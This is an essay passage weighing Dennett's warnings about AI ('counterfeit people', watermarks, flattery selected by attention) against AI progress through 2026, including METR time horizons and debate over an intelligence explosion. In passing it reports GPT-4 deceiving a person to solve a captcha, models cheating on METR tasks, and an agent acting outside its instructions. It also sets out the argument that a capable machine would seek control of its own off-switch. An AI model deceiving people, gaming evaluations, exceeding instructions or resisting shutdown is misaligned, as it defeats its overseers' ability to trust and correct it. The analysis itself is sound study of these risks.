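Dennett had contrasted machines that seize control with people who give it away. These are different ways to lose control, and the difference matters for prevention, because a test that catches a bad sepsis alarm won't catch a machine pursuing its own goal. It matters much less once people can no longer take control back. They are then in the position he had dismissed as the punch line of an urban legend, whether a machine seized power or they handed it over one reasonable step at a time. Of the dangers he named, only the collapse of the Internet remains clearly separate from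 superintelligence, because it requires no intelligent machine.

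## Dennett's later warnings, from counterfeit people to the extinction statement

In 2015, Dennett wrote about machines that did nothing until people gave them something to do. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he began to warn about machines that could talk people into giving up control. In May 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic against "counterfeit people", his name for AI systems that pass as human, and signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. He repeated the warning about counterfeit people in interviews until he died in April 2024. His signature is hard to reconcile with his contempt for fears of superintelligence, which he continued to express afterward.

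### The intentional stance as a weakness

The essay, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* excerpted at length, begins by arguing that societies have always treated counterfeiting money as a very serious crime because it undermines trust. Dennett wrote that AI now let anyone make counterfeit people who could pass for real online, and he called these fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". His main concern, according to Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), was the destruction of trust rather than job losses.

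Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that a personal experience may have contributed to Dennett's alarm. Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had used GPT-3 to build DigiDan, a chatbot trained on Dennett's writings. DigiDan and Dennett both answered ten philosophical questions, and experts on Dennett's work tried to tell the answers apart. The experts did better than chance but sometimes mistook DigiDan's answers for Dennett's.

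The essay is short and makes many claims at once. Its main argument seems to be:

1. People treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and can hardly stop themselves.
2. AI allows anybody to make things that talk sensibly, and the richest companies and governments can make them in huge numbers.
3. So whoever controls these systems can use people's trust to mislead and manipulate them.
4. People who notice this will start to distrust everyone online, or stop paying attention altogether.
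5. Democracy and freedom depend on informed citizens who can trust and reason with one another.
6. So counterfeit people threaten democracy and freedom, and governments should outlaw them.

Steps 3 and 4 describe opposite failures, too much trust and too little. They partly limit each other, because someone who distrusts every stranger online is harder to manipulate, but honest strangers can't persuade her either. Schliesser disputed step 5 because he thought that no large democracy has ever had well-informed voters, and that parties, the press and interest groups make up for some of what voters don't know.

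In the first premise, Dennett's best-known idea, the intentional stance, becomes a liability for its users. He had recommended the stance to his imaginary chess player because it works, but in the essay, as Schliesser quotes it, he describes the inclination to take it toward anything that talks as "easy to invoke and almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

The intentional stance predicts behavior well, but it can become a weakness because the person using it has to decide which goals to ascribe. The rules settle this in chess, but in conversation people judge a speaker's goals mostly by what the speaker says. If a chatbot tells a lonely man it has missed him, he credits it with affection and so expects honest advice from it. If its makers trained it to keep people talking, he would predict its behavior better by ascribing that aim to it. His mistake is ascribing the wrong goal, not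 taking the stance. He could protect himself by using the stance more suspiciously, but if Dennett was right about the experts, few people could keep that up.

### What makes them counterfeit

Several readers thought Dennett's use of the word "counterfeit" conflicted with his own theory. By that theory, a chatbot has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, so it's unclear what it could be faking. One commenter at Daily Nous complained that Dennett now had to distinguish real intentional systems from counterfeit ones, and that "he owes us some criteria."

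Another commenter replied that Dennett had mentioned only counterfeit people, not counterfeit intentional systems, and had never equated the two. Schliesser agreed that something can be an intentional system without being a person, which is a moral or legal status. Dennett had explained the difference in a 1976 paper that gave six conditions for being a person, only one of which was being an intentional system. Others included the ability to treat someone else as a person in return, the use of language and a special kind of self-consciousness.

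A forged $20 bill is real paper and ink, but it is a forgery because no government backs it. A counterfeit person may likewise have real beliefs and goals, but it lacks the standing it appears to have, because nobody can hold it to a promise or punish it for lying. The robot in Dennett's seminar was disqualified from signing a contract for the same reason.

Dennett can answer the charge of inconsistency, but his answer might not hold for future machines. His theory has no sharp line between thermostats and people, and one of those machines might meet all six conditions. It would then no longer be counterfeit, and he would have to rely on his advice not to build artificial colleagues at all. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a reply that would still apply in that case. Powerful people have always been able to hire others to deceive the public, and AI would give them more deceivers and tighter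 control over them, whether or not the machines counted as persons.

The same article also speculates that educated people dislike these systems because the systems threaten an advantage they hold. It cites three studies of different kinds of work in which less skilled workers gained most from generative AI. Like Dennett's own account of why people believe in the singularity, this speculation offers a reason someone might hold a view but does not address the argument for it. The article concedes that the speculation does not address the dangers of manipulation.

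### Watermarks and penalties

Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" other people's. His model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many color copiers detect, which stops them from copying the notes. AI companies would put a mark that was similarly hard to remove in their systems' output. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detected the mark and interrupted the message with a warning. Anyone who disabled a watermark would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for misuse of their products even if nobody could prove negligence or bad intent.

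A few weeks before his death, Dennett told the physicist Brian Keating in a podcast interview, transcribed by Podchaser (2024), why he thought this could work. Hardly anyone inspects a $20 bill, he said, because the law has made forgery not worth the trouble. A watermark would also make guilt easier to prove, since anyone who released a fake without one could hardly claim to have done so by accident.

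Dennett had this idea before ChatGPT, writing in his 2019 article on Watson and AI consciousness that people who create or use an AI that impersonates a human being should go to jail. Language models made the proposal urgent because they could impersonate people well and almost anybody could use them to do it.

The comparison with banknotes is weakest for plain text. A copier has to scan the pattern to reproduce the bill, but someone can remove the mark from a chatbot's message by rewording it, or run a downloadable model that never adds one. An imperfect system could still help. Suppose machines pretending to be people write 100 of every 1,000 messages, and software flags 90 of those. That leaves 10 fakes among 910 unflagged messages, or about one in 90 instead of one in ten, so people could reasonably trust unflagged messages more than before. But those 10 would come from the people most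 willing to break the law, who would benefit from the extra trust.

Schliesser worried more that the system would work too well, and that fear of impostors could lead to a surveillance society, which would damage trust in a different way. He argued that forged money had mainly hurt rulers, who lost some control over taxes and payments, and that states reduced the penalties for forgery once parliaments took over from kings. Societies already limit identity fraud with passwords, passports and meetings in person. He still shared Dennett's concern and wanted carefully drafted laws soon.

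### Software that spreads by holding attention

The essay mostly describes fakes that people make on purpose. In December 2023, Dennett told the BBC that manipulative systems could also become common without a manipulator. People copy software that holds their attention and neglect the rest, so the software that holds attention best will multiply "without any intention at all". He had hinted at this in The Atlantic, where he wrote that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce, and that evolution "is not restricted to living organisms."

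The argument requires three conditions. Programs have to differ in how well they hold attention, copies have to resemble their originals, and the programs that hold attention better have to get copied more. Suppose that a share p₀ of chatbots flatter their users and the rest are candid, and that each month people copy the flattering kind w times as often. After t months the share p of flatterers is given by

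p / (1 − p) = wᵗ × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

If flatterers start at 1 percent and have an advantage of 10 percent a month (w = 1.1), they make up about half of all chatbots after four years and 99 percent after eight. In this example, flattery spreads without anyone wanting it to or having to notice. Like the gazelle's leaps, the flattery has a free-floating rationale.

This danger differs from the one Dennett described in 2015. He worried then that people would trust machines too much, and he thought they could avoid that mistake by not deceiving themselves. A satellite navigation system doesn't get better at making drivers depend on it, whereas on his later account, the software that survives is the kind that makes the mistake hard to avoid. In 2019 he had called machines "helpless by themselves", but software can spread despite being helpless, as a virus does when a host copies it.

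Dennett accepted that comparison in the Keating interview. He said that biologists were ahead of AI researchers because they keep modified organisms in secure laboratories, knowing that anything that replicates can cause a catastrophe if it escapes even once. AI systems are also very good at replicating, he said, and the danger doesn't require bad actors, only "a few slips by second-rate engineers". He said he agreed entirely about this with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had become one of the best-known people warning about AI.

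### GPT-4o's flattery and its return

Two episodes after Dennett's death allow a rough test of the argument. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. It blamed several changes to the training, including a new reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Small trials with users had gone well before the release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

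Dennett had mentioned the general problem to Keating in a discussion of universities. He cited Goodhart's law in the form "when a symptom becomes a target, it ceases to be a good symptom", and said that evolution had discovered it billions of years ago. A thumbs-up is a fair sign that an answer was helpful until a company trains a model to get as many thumbs-ups as possible.

The second episode began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of the old model as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to restore it for subscribers.

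Dennett's argument explains part of what happened in April. The model's flattery came from favoring whatever users rated highly, and nobody at OpenAI had set out to produce it. But the company had chosen to reward high ratings, and it reversed the result after a few days of complaints. That makes what Darwin called unconscious selection a closer match than natural selection, in which no one can notice a harmful result and undo it. Farmers who keep their best animals every year slowly change the breed without planning to, but they can stop whenever they dislike what they see.

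In August the model survived because people had become attached to it, as the argument predicts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The version that came back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and some of the protesters simply liked how it wrote or had built their work around it. GPT-4o also survived without reproducing, since users could not copy it while OpenAI kept its weights private. The company retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. There were only a few new versions, and they came from engineers with some idea of what they wanted rather than from random copying errors. The kind of selection Dennett described would work better on models that anyone can download, alter and pass on, or among many small companies that imitate whichever chatbot keeps its users longest.

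The August protest, in which users got OpenAI to switch GPT-4o back on, also exposed a weakness in the safeguard Dennett preferred. He told Keating that people should keep AI systems "parasitical", a word he took from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who had pointed out that computers never have to find their own energy. People can unplug a machine that depends on them for power. But dependence on a host puts a parasite under pressure to become hard to remove, and a program that depends on people will last longest if they don't want it switched off.

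### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, two weeks after Dennett's essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for public figures to sign. It calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed on the web page for the *Statement on AI Risk* include Dennett, directly below Chalmers, and Ray Kurzweil. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the Center verified every signature by email or personal contact, so Dennett's name is unlikely to be there by mistake.

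Yet in December he told the BBC to "forget about" superintelligence. The following spring, the journalist Gus Carter asked him about the existential threat from machines that think as well as people or better. In The Spectator Australia's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), Dennett replied that some thinkers had imagined an AI might wake up, come to life and enslave humanity, and he dismissed the idea with "Yawn!" He was worried about deepfakes instead, and pointed out that Carter, who was talking to him over Zoom, couldn't be sure he was real. Carter's article doesn't mention the extinction statement. Dennett's record can be interpreted in several ways, each with some evidence behind it.

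Dennett may have read the sentence loosely, as a claim that AI is about as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war. At least one other signatory read it that way. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction, and that he had taken the statement to describe a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over." Dennett's essay had compared counterfeit people with both a pandemic and nuclear weapons, and he told Carter that losing the capacity for trust "could be the end of civilisation". When Keating mentioned that Sam Harris wanted extreme caution about AI, Dennett answered that he was sounding the alarm too, and immediately brought up counterfeit people. On this reading, signing the statement was a convenient way to support a warning he was already giving. But the end of civilization is not extinction,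 and the Center's press release, which Dennett did not sign, ties the statement to "advanced, future AI systems" while listing misinformation among the immediate risks.

Alternatively, Dennett may have taken extinction literally but expected it to come from something other than superintelligence. His essay called losing control of these systems "a real possibility" because they can reproduce, and his remarks to Keating about escaped organisms suggest the same concern. Something that reproduces can be deadly without intelligence, as smallpox shows. Someone with this view could tell people to forget about superintelligence and still want the world to give the risk of extinction a high priority. This reading is incomplete, however, because Dennett described how replicating software could ruin trust, and with it civilization, but not how it could kill everyone.

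Another possibility is that he thought extinction unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. In 2017 he had called other dangers "much more likely" than a race of superintelligent agents, which suggests that he did not rule such agents out. Signing the statement meant supporting a priority without committing to a probability. That would be justified under Huw Price's rule that people may ignore a possible disaster only if its chance is small enough for its size. However, a yawn is an odd response to a risk that one has asked governments to treat like nuclear war. Signing would also have drawn attention to a fear that he had called a distraction for a decade.

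The dates make it less likely that Dennett changed his mind, becoming alarmed in the spring of 2023 and calming down later. Hinton's warnings were in the news that spring, and the alarm in the Atlantic essay surprised Schliesser, who knew Dennett as sunny and optimistic. But Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Daniel Dennett* (2023), a podcast interview released five days after the statement, includes a short passage in which he is as skeptical as before of singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming. He did not calm down about AI in general either. Tufts University's *Reviews, interviews, and videos* lists an interview with the actor Alan Alda that July under the title "Fake People Aren't Funny", and Dennett told Keating in 2024 that he raised the subject with nearly every audience.

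The Keating interview also supports a reading in which the danger depends on a choice that people haven't yet made. Dennett said that AI systems should remain "smart machines, not artificial colleagues", almost the same slogan he had used against Chalmers in 2019, and that giving them as much autonomy as possible would be dangerous. He asked Keating to imagine learning that some person or institution controlled his on-off switch. Keating would then make control of that switch one of his highest priorities, Dennett argued, and a sufficiently clever machine in the same position would be good at getting it. Dennett saw "inklings" of this in a safety test where, as he recalled, GPT-4 had tricked a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. He expected autonomous AI agents to be natural psychopaths because they would be more or less immortal.

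Someone who believes this has good reason to sign a statement about extinction, and can still yawn at people who talk as if machines will come alive whatever anyone does. In 2019 Dennett had conceded that the future would be very bad if market pressure made autonomous AI inevitable. But his argument about the switch applies to any machine with a goal and enough skill to see that being switched off would get in the way, even if the machine isn't conscious or alive. Researchers who fear superintelligence have long used the same reasoning. If Dennett meant what he told Keating, he was yawning at the idea of conscious robots, and had accepted much of the case for worrying about a takeover without them.

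## How the forecasts compare with AI progress since 2020

Dennett told his Brooklyn audience in 2019 that he was not "deathly afraid" of autonomous AI, because the people who thought it was coming soon were "just wrong". He didn't say how soon he meant, and he gave dates for hardly any of his claims about the future of AI. Checking them means restating each as something events could have contradicted by now. Chalmers was more specific, saying in Brockman's transcript that human-level general intelligence is "not happening in the next twenty years", or before March 2039.

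| Claim | A version that events can test | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett, 2015: AI gets its power from mining data, without agency | The strongest systems will find patterns but won't carry out long tasks by themselves | Right about where the power came from, wrong about agency |
| Dennett, 2019: an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries, and nobody knows how to make one | No such agents for decades | Perhaps right about the work, wrong about the wait |
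| Dennett, 2019: smart tools, not artificial colleagues | Companies will build advisers and leave the action to people | Wrong about what companies build, right so far that no machine takes responsibility |
| Dennett, 2015: superintelligence is not worth planning for | People lose nothing by waiting | Defensible in 2015, wrong by 2026 |
| Chalmers, 2019: no human-level general AI within twenty years | None before March 2039 | Undecided, but much shakier than it looked |

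Dennett meant the slogan about tools and colleagues as advice, so the table tests only his hope that people would follow it.

The verdicts depend on how much more AI can do than in 2019 and whether it now carries out tasks by itself. Whether an intelligence explosion is under way is a separate question, because AI could advance in both ways without one.

### Longer tasks and harder problems

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, tracks progress by asking how long a task a model can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as a measure of each task's difficulty. AI agents then attempt each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model, which one can write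 as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

P is the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and b = 1 would finish a 40-hour task half the time and a 10-hour task 80 percent of the time.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person a week, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score the results. The people who set the times also come to each task without background, like new employees.

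The paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 at the earlier rate.

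The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's earlier suite had 228 tasks, only five of which took people 16 hours or more, so it could not measure the strongest models well. Some models also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

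The growth in time horizons is harder to dismiss. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the latest models are far past that range, so this can't explain why their horizons have grown faster.

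Many people besides Dennett expected slower progress. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. That March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, because a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By November, the longest horizon was near the top of her range.

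People already know how to do METR's tasks. In the autumn of 2026, AI also solved problems that nobody had solved. One of them concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each with three parts. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

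In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, the first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines of code for a proof-checking program, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At a line a second for eight hours a day, reading the first version would take more than 600 days, and reading the second would take less than three.

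In Brockman's transcript, Dennett predicted a kind of "black box science" in which people hand problems to machines and may even have proof that the answers are reliable, though no one person understands them. He thought this might make the Nobel Prizes obsolete. He was right about this change in science but badly underestimated how capable the machines would become.

Progress has been slower on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, works best when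 a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded.

### From pattern-finders to agents

Dennett's 2015 essay described well how AI was succeeding. He wrote that researchers had mostly stopped copying human thought and were using supercomputers to "grind out valuable connections and patterns" from data. Large language models began in much the same way, by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Dennett was wrong to expect that a system built this way would remain an autopilot.

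In 2019 Dennett still thought that tailoring such pattern-finders into agents would be very difficult. Part of this turned out to be fairly simple. To test a model as an agent, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, carries out the actions it proposes, and returns the results so it can choose what to do next. Training models to choose well was harder, and companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning to do it. That method is closer to the bottom-up route that he thought would leave people without control.

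Dennett may still have been right about the amount of work, since the industry has probably put many person-centuries of work into AI agents since 2019. But he used that estimate as a reason not to worry about autonomous AI soon, and a large, rich industry can do that much work in a few years.

Agents almost certainly now exist, at least in Chalmers's sense of systems that have goals and some power to achieve them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes an April 2026 report from the research group Epoch, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own, a job Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. Agents also sometimes act outside their instructions, as OpenAI's did in a case that METR investigated in August 2026.

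How much AI agents can do without help depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35 percent at launching it, and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still have trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and that their seemingly finished work may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

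The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures show that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents doing real work succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast of a rapid takeoff, overestimated the length of real tasks that agents could do by more than a hundredfold.

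Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can do a week of ordinary office work, but it is weaker evidence about when agents will be able to. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's current rate or three years at its older one. Naam thinks that agents are improving more slowly than that on real work and that the gap is growing, but OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

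Dennett's distinction between tools and colleagues is still somewhat useful, because nobody can yet hold an AI agent morally responsible for a decision. OpenAI writes that "humans are still central to AI development", but its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, states the aim of safely building an automated AI researcher. The Indian Express gives the target date as March 2028 in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Companies have moved beyond building advisers, as Chalmers said incentives would push them to do.

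### Thorstad's case against an explosion

None of this would surprise the philosopher David Thorstad, whose *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives the kind of detailed argument against the singularity that Dennett never wrote. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that it would then improve itself fast enough and for long enough to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

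A singularity would require extraordinarily fast growth in intelligence. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model that Bostrom proposed, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that a claim of such fast growth needs very strong evidence, because fast growth so often levels off. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve like Bostrom's to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026.

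Thorstad expects growth to slow because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s, they got less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law), but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Companies made up the difference by spending far more and hiring far more people. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI won't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the research problems themselves.

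Bottlenecks could also hold AI back. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which take time to build however clever the designers are. Some physical limits are also close, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

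Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

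Thorstad also answers Chalmers's use of Alan Turing to show that small differences in ability can have large effects on design. He points out that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer.

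### Whether research can outrun its own difficulty

A simple model helps to show what these objections can establish. Suppose that AI capability has just doubled. Let d be the factor by which the next doubling is harder than the last one, measured in hours of research. Let e be the factor by which the better AI raises the amount of research done in a year. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / e.

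If e is greater than d, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which produces a runaway series like the one Chalmers described. If d is greater than e, progress slows even though AI is doing the research. Harder ideas raise d, bottlenecks keep e low, and physical limits eventually make d enormous.

Moore's law gives a rough value for d. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, and the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last (d = 1.14). If every doubling had also doubled the amount of research being done (e = 2), each would have taken 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first had taken two years, infinitely many doublings would have fit into less than five. But better chips did not automatically produce more chip designers, so companies had to hire them.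 A better version of an AI that does research is itself a better researcher, and a company can run many copies of it.

So the diminishing returns in Thorstad's own example are too mild to prevent an explosion by themselves. His point about computing power strengthens the argument. If it takes ten doublings of hardware to double intelligence, then d is 1.14 multiplied by itself ten times, or nearly 4, and progress slows even if e is 2. The break-even point is about five doublings of hardware for each doubling of intelligence.

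Nobody knows how to measure a doubling of intelligence. Thorstad's chess example depends on the Elo rating, in which a 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds. If a player's rating rises by a fixed amount each year, the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply, so the same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially, and METR did so a year later with its time horizon. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always represents the same improvement. If he is right, neither the growth in METR's horizon nor the growth in chess ratings can prove whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

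The results of 2026 weaken one of Thorstad's reasons for expecting bottlenecks. He suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best possible because researchers had worked on methods such as search for so long. But AI found a fundamentally faster way to solve 3-SAT, one of the most studied search problems in computer science. AI also found a faster way to multiply very large tables of numbers, an operation that AI systems use constantly. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) explains that the new method multiplies two n-by-n tables in about n²·²⁵ steps, compared with about n²·³⁷ for the best earlier one. For n = 10,000, the new method would be about three times as fast, ignoring fixed overhead, which can be very large in practice. OpenAI's AI also proved that no method can lower the exponent further, which supports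 Thorstad's view that every such process has a limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Thorstad had emphasized the slowing of Moore's law, which matters less if progress comes mainly from software. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if AI gave a company a thousand good ideas, the company might have to wait months for enough computers to test them.

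### Is AI speeding up AI?

To look for signs of this process, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

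According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speedup, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of it. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the earlier level. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

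This is good evidence that AI is helping to improve AI, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the figure was 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic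 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The report also illustrates Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, they wouldn't imply that the company was progressing 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share a of the necessary work by a factor s, the whole becomes faster by

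1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

With s = 12 and a = 0.55, the result is about 2. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied similar reasoning to programming. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work that AI can't speed up or replace, even instantaneous coding would only double their output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

By the same formula, if AI could speed up 90 percent of the work by the same factor of 12, progress would be almost six times as fast. But people will limit the pace as long as they have to do most of the work that AI still does badly, such as choosing research directions and judging results. McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that progress could accelerate further by default.

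Mowshowitz expects these limits to fall soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away, and that there is no clear bottleneck. METR also found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Naive extrapolations can also fail, as the population forecast for 2026 did.

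OpenAI's figures need similar care. In September the company reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a human researcher worked, which Fortune (2026) described as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the number measures only how long the agents ran. Three agents that spend all day on a bad idea would count as three agent-workdays. OpenAI warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", according to Gear Live (2026).

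An intelligence explosion is therefore still unproved. AI has sped up AI research at one leading company, probably by a good deal, but a single increase could be part of a runaway series or just a temporary burst. In the model's terms, METR found that AI raises the amount of useful research, so e is greater than 1, but nobody has shown that e is greater than d. The evidence would be stronger if the pace kept rising from one generation of models to the next while staff and computing power grew no faster than before.

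### Chalmers's deadline and the case for planning

Chalmers's forecast has more than twelve years left. He can point to the failures of judgment in METR's tests, and to models that miss questions most people find easy, as reasons to think that general human-level AI hasn't arrived. But he made the forecast when he thought nobody was close to human-level AI, and OpenAI now hopes to have an automated researcher eleven years before his deadline. He also said that superintelligence would not come within fifty years. If it comes sooner, he will have made much the same mistake about timing as Dennett, though he took the possibility far more seriously.

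Dennett's view that superintelligence wasn't worth planning for is harder to test, because it was a judgment about priorities. Thorstad offers the best defense. If a danger is far away, today's safety work may be useless by the time the danger arrives, just as methods for making the rule-based programs of the 1980s safe would do little to make a language model safe. Later generations will also know more and have more money. In 2015 nobody could have tested a safety method on anything like the systems of 2026, so a skeptic could reasonably have thought it was too early for most practical work.

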